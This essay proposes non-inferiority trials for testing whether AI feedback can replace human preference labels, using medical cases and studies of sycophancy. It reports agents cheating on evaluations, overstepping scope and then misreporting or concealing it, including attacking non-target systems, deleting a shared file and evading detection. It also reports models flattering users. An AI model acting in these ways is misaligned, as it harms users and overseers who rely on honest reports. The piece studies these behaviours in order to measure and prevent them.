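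Repeated substitution preserves improvements as well as faults, and the drug simulations seem to contain an example. When new drugs varied widely and were on average as good as the current standard, an ineffective drug was approved in 2.3% of series, compared with 6.6% when new drugs were on average only as good as the first drug. This is probably because some new drugs were much better than the standard and replaced it, so later drugs started from a higher level.

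But a chain of substitutions can improve only if whoever chooses each new standard can recognize real improvement. The simulated trials met this condition by measuring patients' outcomes. If the old judge decides which new judge is better, the chain may favor judges that share the old one's mistakes.

Greater capability also doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. Omar and colleagues found that a small model agreed with people on conversational safety more closely than several stronger judges did. A very capable judge may be able to predict that people dislike flattery and still reward it, if its training reinforced doing so. I expect capability to help most where answers can be checked and least where the question is what people want, but the evidence for this is limited.

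An experiment could separate the effects of inheritance and capability. Researchers would train a judge on human labels, a second judge on the first one's labels, a third on the second's, and so on, all from the same base model. They would then repeat the chain with a stronger base model. Each judge would label the same pairs of answers to train otherwise identical assistants, and people would compare those assistants blind with one trained on human labels. Any decline along a chain would measure inheritance, because capability stays the same. The gap between the two chains would measure the benefit of capability. If the stronger chain's results held steady or improved over four or five generations, including on length, flattery and rare harms, the case for worrying about biocreep would be much weaker. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

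### Keeping the original standard

The cheapest safeguard is a fixed set of human labels that developers never use for training. Each new judge has to agree with those labels about as well as people agree with each other, regardless of how its predecessor performed. This catches a bias that builds up gradually, because the labels stay the same when the judge is replaced.

However, a preserved set goes out of date. Its answers come from old models, so a judge that does well on them may still reward a fault that only newer models have. The set also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to choose between judges, since the chosen judge may just suit that set. Developers could keep part of it out of these comparisons and add a few hundred newly labelled pairs with each model generation, while keeping enough old pairs to check that the annotators' standards haven't shifted.

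Human labels can also help to anchor training itself. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple linear model, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, the multiplier is at most

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + ... + 1/n²,

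which never exceeds about 1.64. After seven generations, that means 7 times the original error with replacement and about 1.5 times with accumulation. The result concerns random error in generated data, and a bias shared by every judge wouldn't shrink in the same way. It still suggests that throwing away the original human labels when a new judge arrives is a bad idea.

A limit on total loss addresses biocreep more directly. The developer might decide that AI feedback must keep at least 90% of the effect of human feedback, however many replacements there are. It could enforce this by dividing the allowed loss between the steps. For seven replacements, each would have to keep 98.5%, because 0.985⁷ is about 0.9. If human feedback beats the baseline 75% of the time, the minimum win rate at each step would be 49.6%, and even two equally good models would need about 57,000 comparisons to pass.

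Comparing the latest model directly with a model trained on human feedback takes far fewer comparisons. The floor is then 47.3%, and the test needs only about 1,300 comparisons if the two models are equally good. Accumulated losses are also easier to detect. If seven steps had reduced the effect to 48% of its original size, about 100 comparisons with the human-feedback model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas a single 10% loss would require about 2,700.

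The comparator must always be trained on human labels, but it can't be an old model. A 2026 model trained on poor labels would still easily beat InstructGPT because its baseline is much stronger, and the gain in capability would hide the damage done by the labels. Developers therefore need to train one copy of the current baseline on human labels and another on the latest AI labels, then compare the two. The human labels should include fresh ones on the current baseline's answers, since labels for much older answers would put the copy trained on them at a disadvantage.

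This periodic return to a human-feedback arm is the strongest remedy and the most expensive, since it needs new labels and an extra training run. A developer could do it at every third replacement and compare the judges in between only with their predecessors. Under the 90% rule, the effect could then fall to 73% before the next return, because a model that passed at 90% could be followed by two that each keep only 90% of their predecessor's effect. Developers who find that too low will have to return more often. The EMA draft recommends a stricter margin when researchers expect the constancy assumption to fail. A stricter margin also makes sense between returns, especially after a major change to the baseline or the training method.

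A new AI judge might also replace human feedback as the reference, as a superior drug can replace the standard treatment. It should first beat human feedback in a trial graded by people, then again in a second trial, because luck usually accounts for part of the top score among several candidates. Until then, developers have to keep AI-made labels out of the human arm, or the reference will change as the AI judges change.

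## Outcomes that matter beyond benchmark scores

Returning to a human-feedback arm keeps the standard of comparison from drifting, but a trial's value also depends on the outcome it measures. Nearly all the studies described so far measured which answer raters preferred or how well a model did on a test. These are surrogate endpoints, convenient measures used in place of the outcomes people care about, such as whether users end up better informed or make better decisions.

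### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers use surrogates because the real outcome can take years to appear. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an example of a surrogate that works. Lowering it doesn't benefit the patient immediately, but trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug only had to be shown to lower blood pressure.

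Extra heartbeats after a heart attack once looked like a similar surrogate. Patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this suppression also prevented deaths. It randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the design ensured success on the surrogate.

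After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two-thirds of the deaths were from arrhythmias, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

A surrogate can fail in this way when a treatment also affects the real outcome by another route, or when the surrogate is only a sign of the underlying problem. If extra heartbeats are a symptom of a damaged heart, removing them leaves the damage in place.

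None of the safeguards in the earlier sections would have detected this. In a well-run non-inferiority trial of encainide against flecainide, with suppression of extra heartbeats as the outcome, both drugs would have clearly beaten placebo, which would have demonstrated assay sensitivity. Encainide would probably have passed, even though both drugs were killing patients.

The opposite mistake is to generalize too far from one failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors extended CAST's result from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. Similarly, rater preference may still be a good guide to the quality of summaries even if it turns out to be a bad one for personal advice.

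### What preferences and scores stand in for

AI feedback adds a proxy to the two that human feedback already relies on. The AI judge's label is a proxy for a person's label, which is itself a proxy for what raters will think of the finished model. The raters' opinion is in turn a proxy for the model's effect on the people who use it. Agreement studies test the first proxy and human-graded training experiments test the second, but few studies have tested the third.

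*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, September 2026) compared AI judgments with user engagement on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions. Vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a question, so they compared each answer only with others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

Four AI judges then ranked answers to the same question. Their average correlations with the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means no relationship. A simple predictor using scores for each answer's logic, emotion and expression reached 0.36, so the votes were not just noise.

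When researchers asked language models to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. But the real answers with the most votes tended to be more emotional and strikingly written, and explicit reasoning was slightly more common in answers with fewer votes.

But in a separate test, 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones and preferred the AI answer 60% of the time (95% interval 52–68%), even though they nearly always thought the real answer looked more human. The two results don't contradict each other, because they compare different sets of answers. They suggest that checking AI judgment against votes would lead to a more pessimistic conclusion than checking it against raters.

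Zhang and colleagues seem right to treat votes as a sign of engagement rather than a direct measure of preference. An angry or funny answer can collect thousands of votes without being true, so an AI judge that ignores votes may still work well. Although the study is a poor reason to train models on votes, it does support deciding which outcome matters before choosing how to measure it.

### Flattery

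The strongest evidence that people's ratings can be misleading concerns flattery, or sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

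The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most outsiders thought they were wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not.

In the live conversations, participants who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given candid replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering ones.

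Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so telling raters to reward objectivity may not do much to reduce this preference.

If the ratings in the live experiment were normally distributed, with the spread implied by the published interval, a randomly chosen rating of the flattering chatbot would be higher than one of the candid chatbot roughly 59% of the time. Suppose human feedback produced the flattering model and AI feedback the candid one. A 59% win rate for the human-feedback model is well outside a five-point margin, so AI feedback would fail the trial because it had produced the better model. It would pass easily if it had produced the flattering model instead.

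The experiments measured intentions and written messages, so they don't show how many participants went on to repair a relationship. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement, so the results only compare flattery with disapproval.

Who does the rating also matters. Paid annotators usually judge someone else's conversation, and the Reddit readers, who had nothing at stake, readily told posters they were wrong. Annotators may therefore reward flattery less than users do. But the participants in the imagined disputes had nothing at stake either, and they still rated flattery higher when asked to take the user's point of view. Developers who tell annotators to imagine being the user may be leading them to reward flattery too.

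### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's checks also failed to catch flattery in an update to its GPT-4o model. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on most offline tests, including tests of its behavior. In an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive signals. The company later called this the wrong decision.

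The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what the main signal consisted of. The case is therefore more direct evidence against relying on users' ratings of their own conversations than against relying on paid annotators' labels. It also supports one form of human judgment, because the people who noticed something wrong were experts who had spent time talking to the model.

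The experiments and the withdrawn update are both evidence against at least some common forms of human feedback, so matching human feedback may be too low a bar. In an invented example, a baseline model endorses 30% of users' harmful plans, the same model trained with human feedback endorses 50%, and the same model trained with AI feedback endorses 49%. AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback here, but both made the model worse. It makes no sense to ask how much of human feedback's benefit AI feedback retains, because human feedback had no benefit on this outcome.

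A claim that AI feedback can replace human feedback needs a different standard for flattery. The developer could set a maximum rate at which the model endorses harmful plans, or require AI feedback to do better than both human feedback and the baseline.

AI feedback might well meet such a standard, because a developer can tell an AI judge to penalize flattery and it will apply the instruction to every pair. But the judge may come from the same family of models that sided with 51% of the Reddit posters. A model that writes flattering answers won't necessarily reward them as a judge, and a developer can easily test whether it does by giving it pairs of replies to posts on which outsiders have already reached a verdict.

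### How a mammography trial chose its outcomes

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden is a good example of how to test whether AI can take over some human judgment. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system sorted the scans by risk, sent some to one radiologist and the rest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

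The first results were about cancer detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites later rates of 6.4 with AI support and 5.0 without it, and 44% less reading for radiologists.

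A higher detection rate is still a surrogate outcome, because AI could find more slow-growing tumors that would never have harmed anyone while missing a few dangerous ones. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which include the cancers that screening missed. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

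Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% non-inferiority margin.

The trial passed narrowly. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with an 18% increase, so the trial would have failed with a 15% margin. It needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare. Multiplying the rate by the number of women in each arm gives only about 82 cases in one arm and 93 in the other.

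Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI support (80.5%) than without it (73.8%). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both arms. The gain in sensitivity is encouraging but doesn't replace the interval-cancer result, because finding extra harmless tumors would also raise sensitivity, even if the AI system missed just as many dangerous ones.

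The MASAI trial could have ended with its detection results, which were good and came years earlier. Evaluating AI feedback only by rater preference is much like evaluating AI-supported screening only by detection. However, MASAI doesn't show that AI can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Its closest counterpart in alignment is a mixture of human and AI labels.

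### Six outcomes a replacement claim should cover

The most important outcome in MASAI was interval cancer, and follow-up eventually showed which women had cancer. A general assistant has many uses and no single equivalent outcome. The table lists the outcomes that a claim to replace human feedback should cover at a minimum.

| Outcome | What to measure in each arm | What raters of single answers miss |
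|---|---|---|
| Honesty and calibration | Stated confidence against accuracy, and the model's account of its actions against the logs | Confident errors they can't check |
| Cheating on agent tasks | Share of runs with a prohibited shortcut, judged from the full record | Anything the final answer leaves out |
| Behavior in unfamiliar situations | Failures in scenarios that outsiders write after training, and findings of blind audits | Habits that appear only in other settings |
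| Rare severe harms | Verified incidents per million tasks | Nearly all of them |
| Effects on users over weeks | Later decisions, regret and reliance among randomly assigned users | Everything that happens after the rating |
| Effects on groups with different values | Ratings and outcomes within each group | Losses that other groups' gains conceal |

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Suppose two models each get 75% of questions right. One states 90% confidence in every answer and scores 0.21, while the other states 75% and scores 0.19. Raters who can't check the answers may well prefer the first model because it sounds more certain. Calibration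 tests use questions with known answers, so they avoid the biases of both human raters and AI judges.

Honesty also includes what a model tells people about its own actions. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, and all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A trial can use the same method by asking each arm's model directly what it did and comparing its answers with the logs.

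### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent can appear to succeed at a task by breaking the rules. The AI Security Institute counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that the five models cheated in 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. The cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target.

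According to the article, the institute also thinks cheating depends heavily on the specific training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on capability. If so, two arms with identical capabilities could cheat at different rates because their labels came from different sources.

Recent figures suggest that cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

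*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. A rater who saw only that the space was free would have scored this as a success.

The spread in rates shows that the test can detect large differences, but these models differ in far more than their preference labels. The gap between the two arms of a trial might be much smaller.

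Cheating can also distort other results. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents solving test problems with information they would not have in a realistic setting, so an arm that cheats more could look more capable. There is also some evidence that cheating can spread. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

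AI feedback may have an advantage over human feedback here. An agent's record of its actions can run to hundreds of pages. An AI judge can read all of it, while an annotator paid by the task will probably read only the final report. But the AI Security Institute, which used an AI monitor to detect cheating, treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss cases. As with any AI grader, the monitor in a trial should have no connection with the AI judge that supplied the labels. People should also check a random sample of runs from both arms, including runs that the monitor passed.

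### Unfamiliar situations and rare severe harms

*Teaching Claude Why* found that training on cases that resemble a test can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere. The comparison should therefore measure how each model behaves in situations that neither the human nor the AI labels covered. Outsiders should write these test scenarios after training and keep them secret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for the same reason. Auditors can then run blind audits, which include a model with a planted flaw, to look for problems that the scenarios don't cover.

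In the AI Security Institute's study, an accident created an unfamiliar situation when the researchers set up the environment incorrectly and made one task impossible. According to 茄子, the model kept looking for a solution and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A trial could include impossible tasks on purpose and record whether each model stops and reports the problem.

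Severe harms are harder to measure because they are rare, and collections of incidents give only a partial picture. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to avoid detection. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports from users. An AI classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible.

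The 3.4% is a share of reported incidents, not of all tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause severe harm. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a slightly wrong answer. To compare a model trained with human feedback to one trained with AI feedback, researchers need to know how many tasks each performed. After both models had passed safety tests in simulated environments, a developer could randomly assign a small share of real tasks to each one. Investigators who didn't know which model was involved would then verify every suspected incident.

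Even a large rollout may produce too few severe incidents to compare. Less serious events of the same type, such as deleting a file that could be restored, are more common and could serve as a surrogate. After CAST, though, a developer should want evidence that whatever reduces minor incidents also reduces severe ones. If AI labels taught a model to avoid only easily noticed mistakes, minor incidents could become rarer while severe ones did not.

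### Effects on users over weeks

Most preference labels record a person's reaction within minutes of reading an answer. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, on OpenAI's user forum).

Cheng and colleagues found their effects after a single conversation, so the results don't show whether the effects would fade as people learned to discount a chatbot that always agrees, or grow as people used it more often. Participants were more willing to return to the flattering model, which makes the second possibility worth taking seriously.

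A trial could randomly assign consenting users to a model trained on human feedback or one trained on AI feedback for a month or two. For personal advice, researchers could ask at the end whether users had acted on the advice and whether they regretted it. If the advice concerned a dispute, they could also ask the other person whether things had improved. For factual work, they could count the errors that ended up in what users wrote, and for learning, they could test how well users did without the model. Collecting these measures takes far more effort than collecting preference labels, and many users will drop out. If dissatisfied users leave first, the worse model will seem better than it is, so researchers should follow up with people who stop using it.

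Developers could also compare immediate ratings with the later outcomes. If the answers people liked on the first day also served them well a month later, developers could rely on quick ratings with more confidence for that use. Blood pressure became an accepted surrogate in this way. There appears to be no published trial of this kind that compares models trained on human and AI labels.

### Groups with different values

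An overall win rate can hide a loss for a minority of users, as well as rare failures. Suppose the AI-feedback model wins 51% of comparisons among 90% of users and 41% among the other 10%. Its overall win rate is 50%, but its win rate in the smaller group is nine points below an even split. A trial should therefore set a non-inferiority margin for each group and use raters from that group.

The problem grows with the number of users. In 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default can't suit everyone's preferences across so many cultures. The best evidence on flattery comes from English-speaking participants in the United States, and Cheng and colleagues warn that it may not apply where social norms are very different. For example, an answer that Americans see as honest criticism could seem needlessly rude elsewhere.

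Earlier agreement studies found that some AI judges matched certain groups' safety labels less well than others'. Researchers don't yet know whether those groups end up with worse models. Human feedback is also an imperfect standard, because developers have often hired annotators from a narrow range of backgrounds. AI feedback could improve on it if a judge can apply the standards of groups that developers find hard to recruit. Researchers would have to ask members of those groups whether it does, so the evaluation would still need some human judgment even if training used none.

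### Whether human participation matters in itself

All of this assumes that feedback is valuable only for the models it produces. Some people think human participation in training would matter even if it made no difference to those models.

The best argument for this view is an analogy with voting. Even a government that could predict every election result perfectly would have no right to cancel elections, because voting also gives people power over the result, including the power to change their minds, and makes the government answerable to them. Models that advise hundreds of millions of people also have a kind of influence over public life. On this argument, relying on an AI judge would deprive people of a say in how those models behave, even if the judge predicted everyone's preferences perfectly.

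Labelling answers gives the public far less power than voting does, so the public would lose very little if AI replaced every annotator. Annotators follow the developer's instructions, and the developer can discard any labels it doesn't like. Vendors choose the annotators, who don't represent the public and have no say in how the company uses their work. People could have much more influence by helping to write the principles that an AI judge applies or by deciding how much worse than human feedback AI feedback is allowed to be.

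This reply works against the idea that current annotation is a form of self-government, but it doesn't account for the practical check that human annotators provide. A company that wanted its model to promote a political cause would have to instruct thousands of annotators to favor it, and some of them would refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI judge, a few employees could do it by editing a prompt. This risk of abuse concerns outcomes, but comparing two models trained in good faith would never reveal it.

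People seem to care whether a judgment comes from a person. In one of the flattery experiments, Cheng and colleagues showed participants identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposedly human replies higher in quality and trusted their source more, especially its integrity. That experiment was about advice, though, and few users know or ask who labelled the training data. The preference also didn't protect participants from flattery, which swayed both groups about equally.

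A non-inferiority trial can't settle whether participation matters in itself, and developers shouldn't claim that a successful trial has done so. Developers who take the voting argument seriously could let a panel of users reject the AI judge's principles, and publish the panel's decisions. That would give the public more control over the model than paying annotators does now, even if AI produced every label.

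## A trial that could support replacement

There appears to be no published protocol for a non-inferiority trial of AI feedback. The design below is original, and its numbers are planning assumptions, not results. It is for a hypothetical developer that wants to stop buying human preference labels for the next version of its assistant.

### The question

The question "Is AI feedback as good as human feedback?" is too vague to test, because the answer may depend on details it leaves out, such as the wording of the AI judge's prompt. In the Google study, rewording that prompt affected people's preferences more than switching from human to AI labels did.

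Medical statisticians call the precise version of a trial's question an estimand. According to EMA's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), it must specify the treatments, the population, the outcome, how to summarize the outcome, and how to treat cases that don't go to plan. Researchers define the estimand before designing the trial, because a design that suits one estimand may not suit another.

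| Part of the question | Choice in this trial |
|---|---|
| Baseline model | The developer's best supervised model with 30 billion parameters, from the same family as its flagship |
| AI judge | One fixed version of one model, with one fixed prompt |
| Human annotators | Trained people working under supervision, without chatbots, from instructions as detailed as the judge's prompt |
| Tasks | A random sample of requests from consenting users, plus a separate set of dangerous prompts |
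| Training | A reward model and reinforcement learning, with 20,000 labelled pairs of answers per run and the same tuning budget for both kinds of label |
| Main result | The average win rate of AI-feedback models against human-feedback models, over new training runs and new prompts |
| Failed runs | One restart, after which the baseline model stands in |

Passing the trial would support replacement only for the combination tested. A developer who later changed the judge or rewrote its prompt would have to compare the new version with human feedback again.

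### Runs that fail

The last row of the table matters because reinforcement learning sometimes fails, with a model collapsing into repetition or learning to exploit its reward model. Researchers may want to leave such runs out, but the labels may have caused the failure.

Suppose one AI-feedback run in four collapses and produces a model that wins 20% of its comparisons with human-feedback models, while the other three each produce a model that wins 50%. The average across all runs is 42.5%. Excluding the collapsed runs raises it to 50%, so AI feedback passes a test it should have failed. Applying the same exclusion rule to both arms doesn't help if human labels rarely cause a collapse. EMA's addendum warns of the same problem in drug trials, because the patients who stop taking a new drug are often not the ones who would have stopped taking the old one.

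Real training runs can differ enough to matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes training a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Dropping the lowest-scoring run would raise the average from 73.8 to 76.3.

A trial can avoid this bias by copying what the developer would do in practice. The developer would restart a failed run, so the treatment in both arms includes one restart. If the second attempt also fails, the developer has nothing better to release than the baseline, so the raters see the baseline's answers. The AI arm can't fall back on a human-feedback model, because that would be a switch to the other arm's treatment. EMA's draft guideline says researchers shouldn't analyze the results as though such a switch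 were irrelevant.

Researchers have to define failure before training starts, and someone who doesn't know which labels a run used should apply the definition. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so watching the reward isn't enough. Any run that passes the agreed checks goes to the raters, however bad it turns out to be. A run interrupted by a hardware fault doesn't count as a failure, since the labels didn't cause it. Some ratings will also go missing, and one cautious way to fill them in, suggested by the FDA, is to assume that the new treatment is worse by the margin.

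### How many comparisons

For now, ignore differences between runs and suppose that the two models are equally good. The number of independent comparisons that gives them a 90% chance of passing is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / d²,

where d is the margin as a proportion. The 1.96 limits wrong passes to 2.5%, the 1.28 provides the 90% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison when each model is equally likely to win. A five-point margin needs about 1,050 comparisons, a three-point margin 2,900 and a two-point margin 6,600. (The minimum of 385 for a five-point margin was for a perfectly even split, which even equal models seldom produce.)

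Rare harms need far more. If human-feedback models give a harmful answer to one dangerous prompt in 1,000, then ruling out an increase of another one in 1,000 takes

(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.001 / 0.001²,

or about 21,000 prompts per arm. This treats the 1-in-1,000 rate as known. If the trial has to estimate that rate too, and tests whether the ratio between the arms is below 2, it needs about 44,000 per arm. Ruling out a 10% increase would take more than 2 million.

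Ratings also have to be independent, or the trial needs more of them. If m ratings share a rater or a prompt and have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Ratings from three people who judge the same pair of answers might have a correlation of 0.3. The factor is then 1.6, and 1,050 independent comparisons become 1,680 ratings. Ratings from the same person are also correlated, because someone who likes short answers will tend to favor the same model repeatedly. A small correlation has a larger effect when each person rates many pairs. With 50 ratings per person, a correlation of only 0.05 raises the requirement to about 3,600 ratings. Recruiting many raters and giving each about ten comparisons is better, because it keeps the factor at 1.45.

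### Why the unit is the training run

All those comparisons could still involve only two models. The developer wants to know what effect AI labels will have in future training, and two models provide only one observation of that effect, however many people grade them. Similarly, a medical trial that measured one patient's blood pressure a thousand times would still have data on only one patient.

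*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten training runs of a simulated robot that differed only in their random seed. A standard test found a significant difference between two groups of five runs (p = 0.0016), even though the difference was due only to chance.

The reward model is one source of such luck in preference training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. On data similar to their training data, the accuracy of models of the same size had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. Each run in the trial should therefore train its own reward model.

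Most published error bars on preference training don't cover variation between training runs. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports each method's best run, with a standard deviation across instructions. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the standard errors computed by the benchmark's software. *SHARD* (2026) sampled new answers from a fixed model because retraining was too expensive, and acknowledges that this doesn't replace retraining.

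Where researchers did repeat the training, the variation ranged from very small to large enough to reverse the result. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran DPO with five seeds and found an average gain of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. *MLToolBench* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times on a 35-billion-parameter model, and success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. In *Why2Speak* (2026), results varied more between runs than between the two reward objectives, and one objective's effect changed sign from seed to seed.

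An overall score can also hide variation between training runs. *CaveBench* (2026) trained a model twice with KTO, a preference-training algorithm. The two runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. Safety may be equally unstable, at least after ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, and its harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

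To include this variation, the trial trains K pairs of models, each with one human-feedback model and one AI-feedback model. Write σ for the standard deviation of the true win rate from pair to pair, in percentage points, and n for the independent comparisons within each pair. The standard error of the average win rate is

√[(σ² + 2,500/n) / K].

With one pair, 1,050 comparisons and a σ of 3 points, the correct interval is ±6.6 points. The usual calculation ignores σ and gives about ±3 points. The researchers couldn't calculate the correct interval, because a single pair provides no estimate of σ.

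The next table gives the number of pairs needed for 90% power with 1,000 independent comparisons per pair. It uses a t-test on the pairs' win rates, which accounts for estimating σ from the trial itself.

| Margin | σ = 1 point | σ = 3 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 14 pairs |
| 3 points | 7 pairs | 16 pairs | 35 pairs |
| 2 points | 12 pairs | 33 pairs | 75 pairs |

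Grading more comparisons within each pair of runs is a poor substitute for adding more runs. With a three-point margin and a σ of 3, even unlimited comparisons would only reduce the requirement from 16 pairs to 13.

A σ of 3 is a guess. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about two points within each arm, since the difference between two runs varies more than either run does. Two points is within the range reported in published studies, but those studies mostly measured accuracy, not win rates. A small pilot wouldn't give a reliable estimate either. In the Greek experiment, the standard deviation across three runs was 4.4 points, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that with so few runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7.

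The labels also vary by chance, because a different group of annotators would have produced different ones. Each pair of models therefore gets its own batch of 20,000 answer pairs. People label the batch for one model, and the AI judge labels it for the other. If every run used the same batch, the trial would show only that AI labels were as good as that particular set of human labels.

### Who grades the models

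Raters drawn from the assistant's users grade the preference outcome, and none of them supplied training labels. They see two answers in random order and in the same format, without knowing that the models learned from different labels. The statisticians also work blind, with the arms called A and B until they finish the main analysis. Blinding can't prevent some raters from learning to recognize a model's style, but they won't know which style belongs to AI feedback.

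An AI judge could grade many more answers, but it makes systematic errors. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI judge marked answers as right or wrong after seeing a few examples. When most examples were marked right, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the answers hadn't changed. The judge stayed close to the human verdicts when most examples were marked wrong, so the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that judges can also be overconfident about answers from their own model family, which could favor the AI arm.

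Researchers can correct for such errors by having people grade a random part of the sample. The method, prediction-powered inference, has the same logic as the correction that Xia and colleagues apply to training:

corrected win rate = AI judge's figure on all comparisons + (people's figure − AI judge's figure) on the shared sample.

Suppose the AI judge grades 20,000 comparisons and picks the AI-feedback model in 52% of them. People also grade 1,000 of these comparisons, and on that subset the AI judge picks the AI-feedback model 51% of the time, while people pick it 46% of the time. The corrected win rate is 52 + (46 − 51), or 47%.

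*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested corrections of this kind in thousands of simulated scenarios. Ordinary tests on the raw AI scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept their intended error rate. Its software requires at least 15 human labels, because with very few labels the method can do worse than using the human labels alone.

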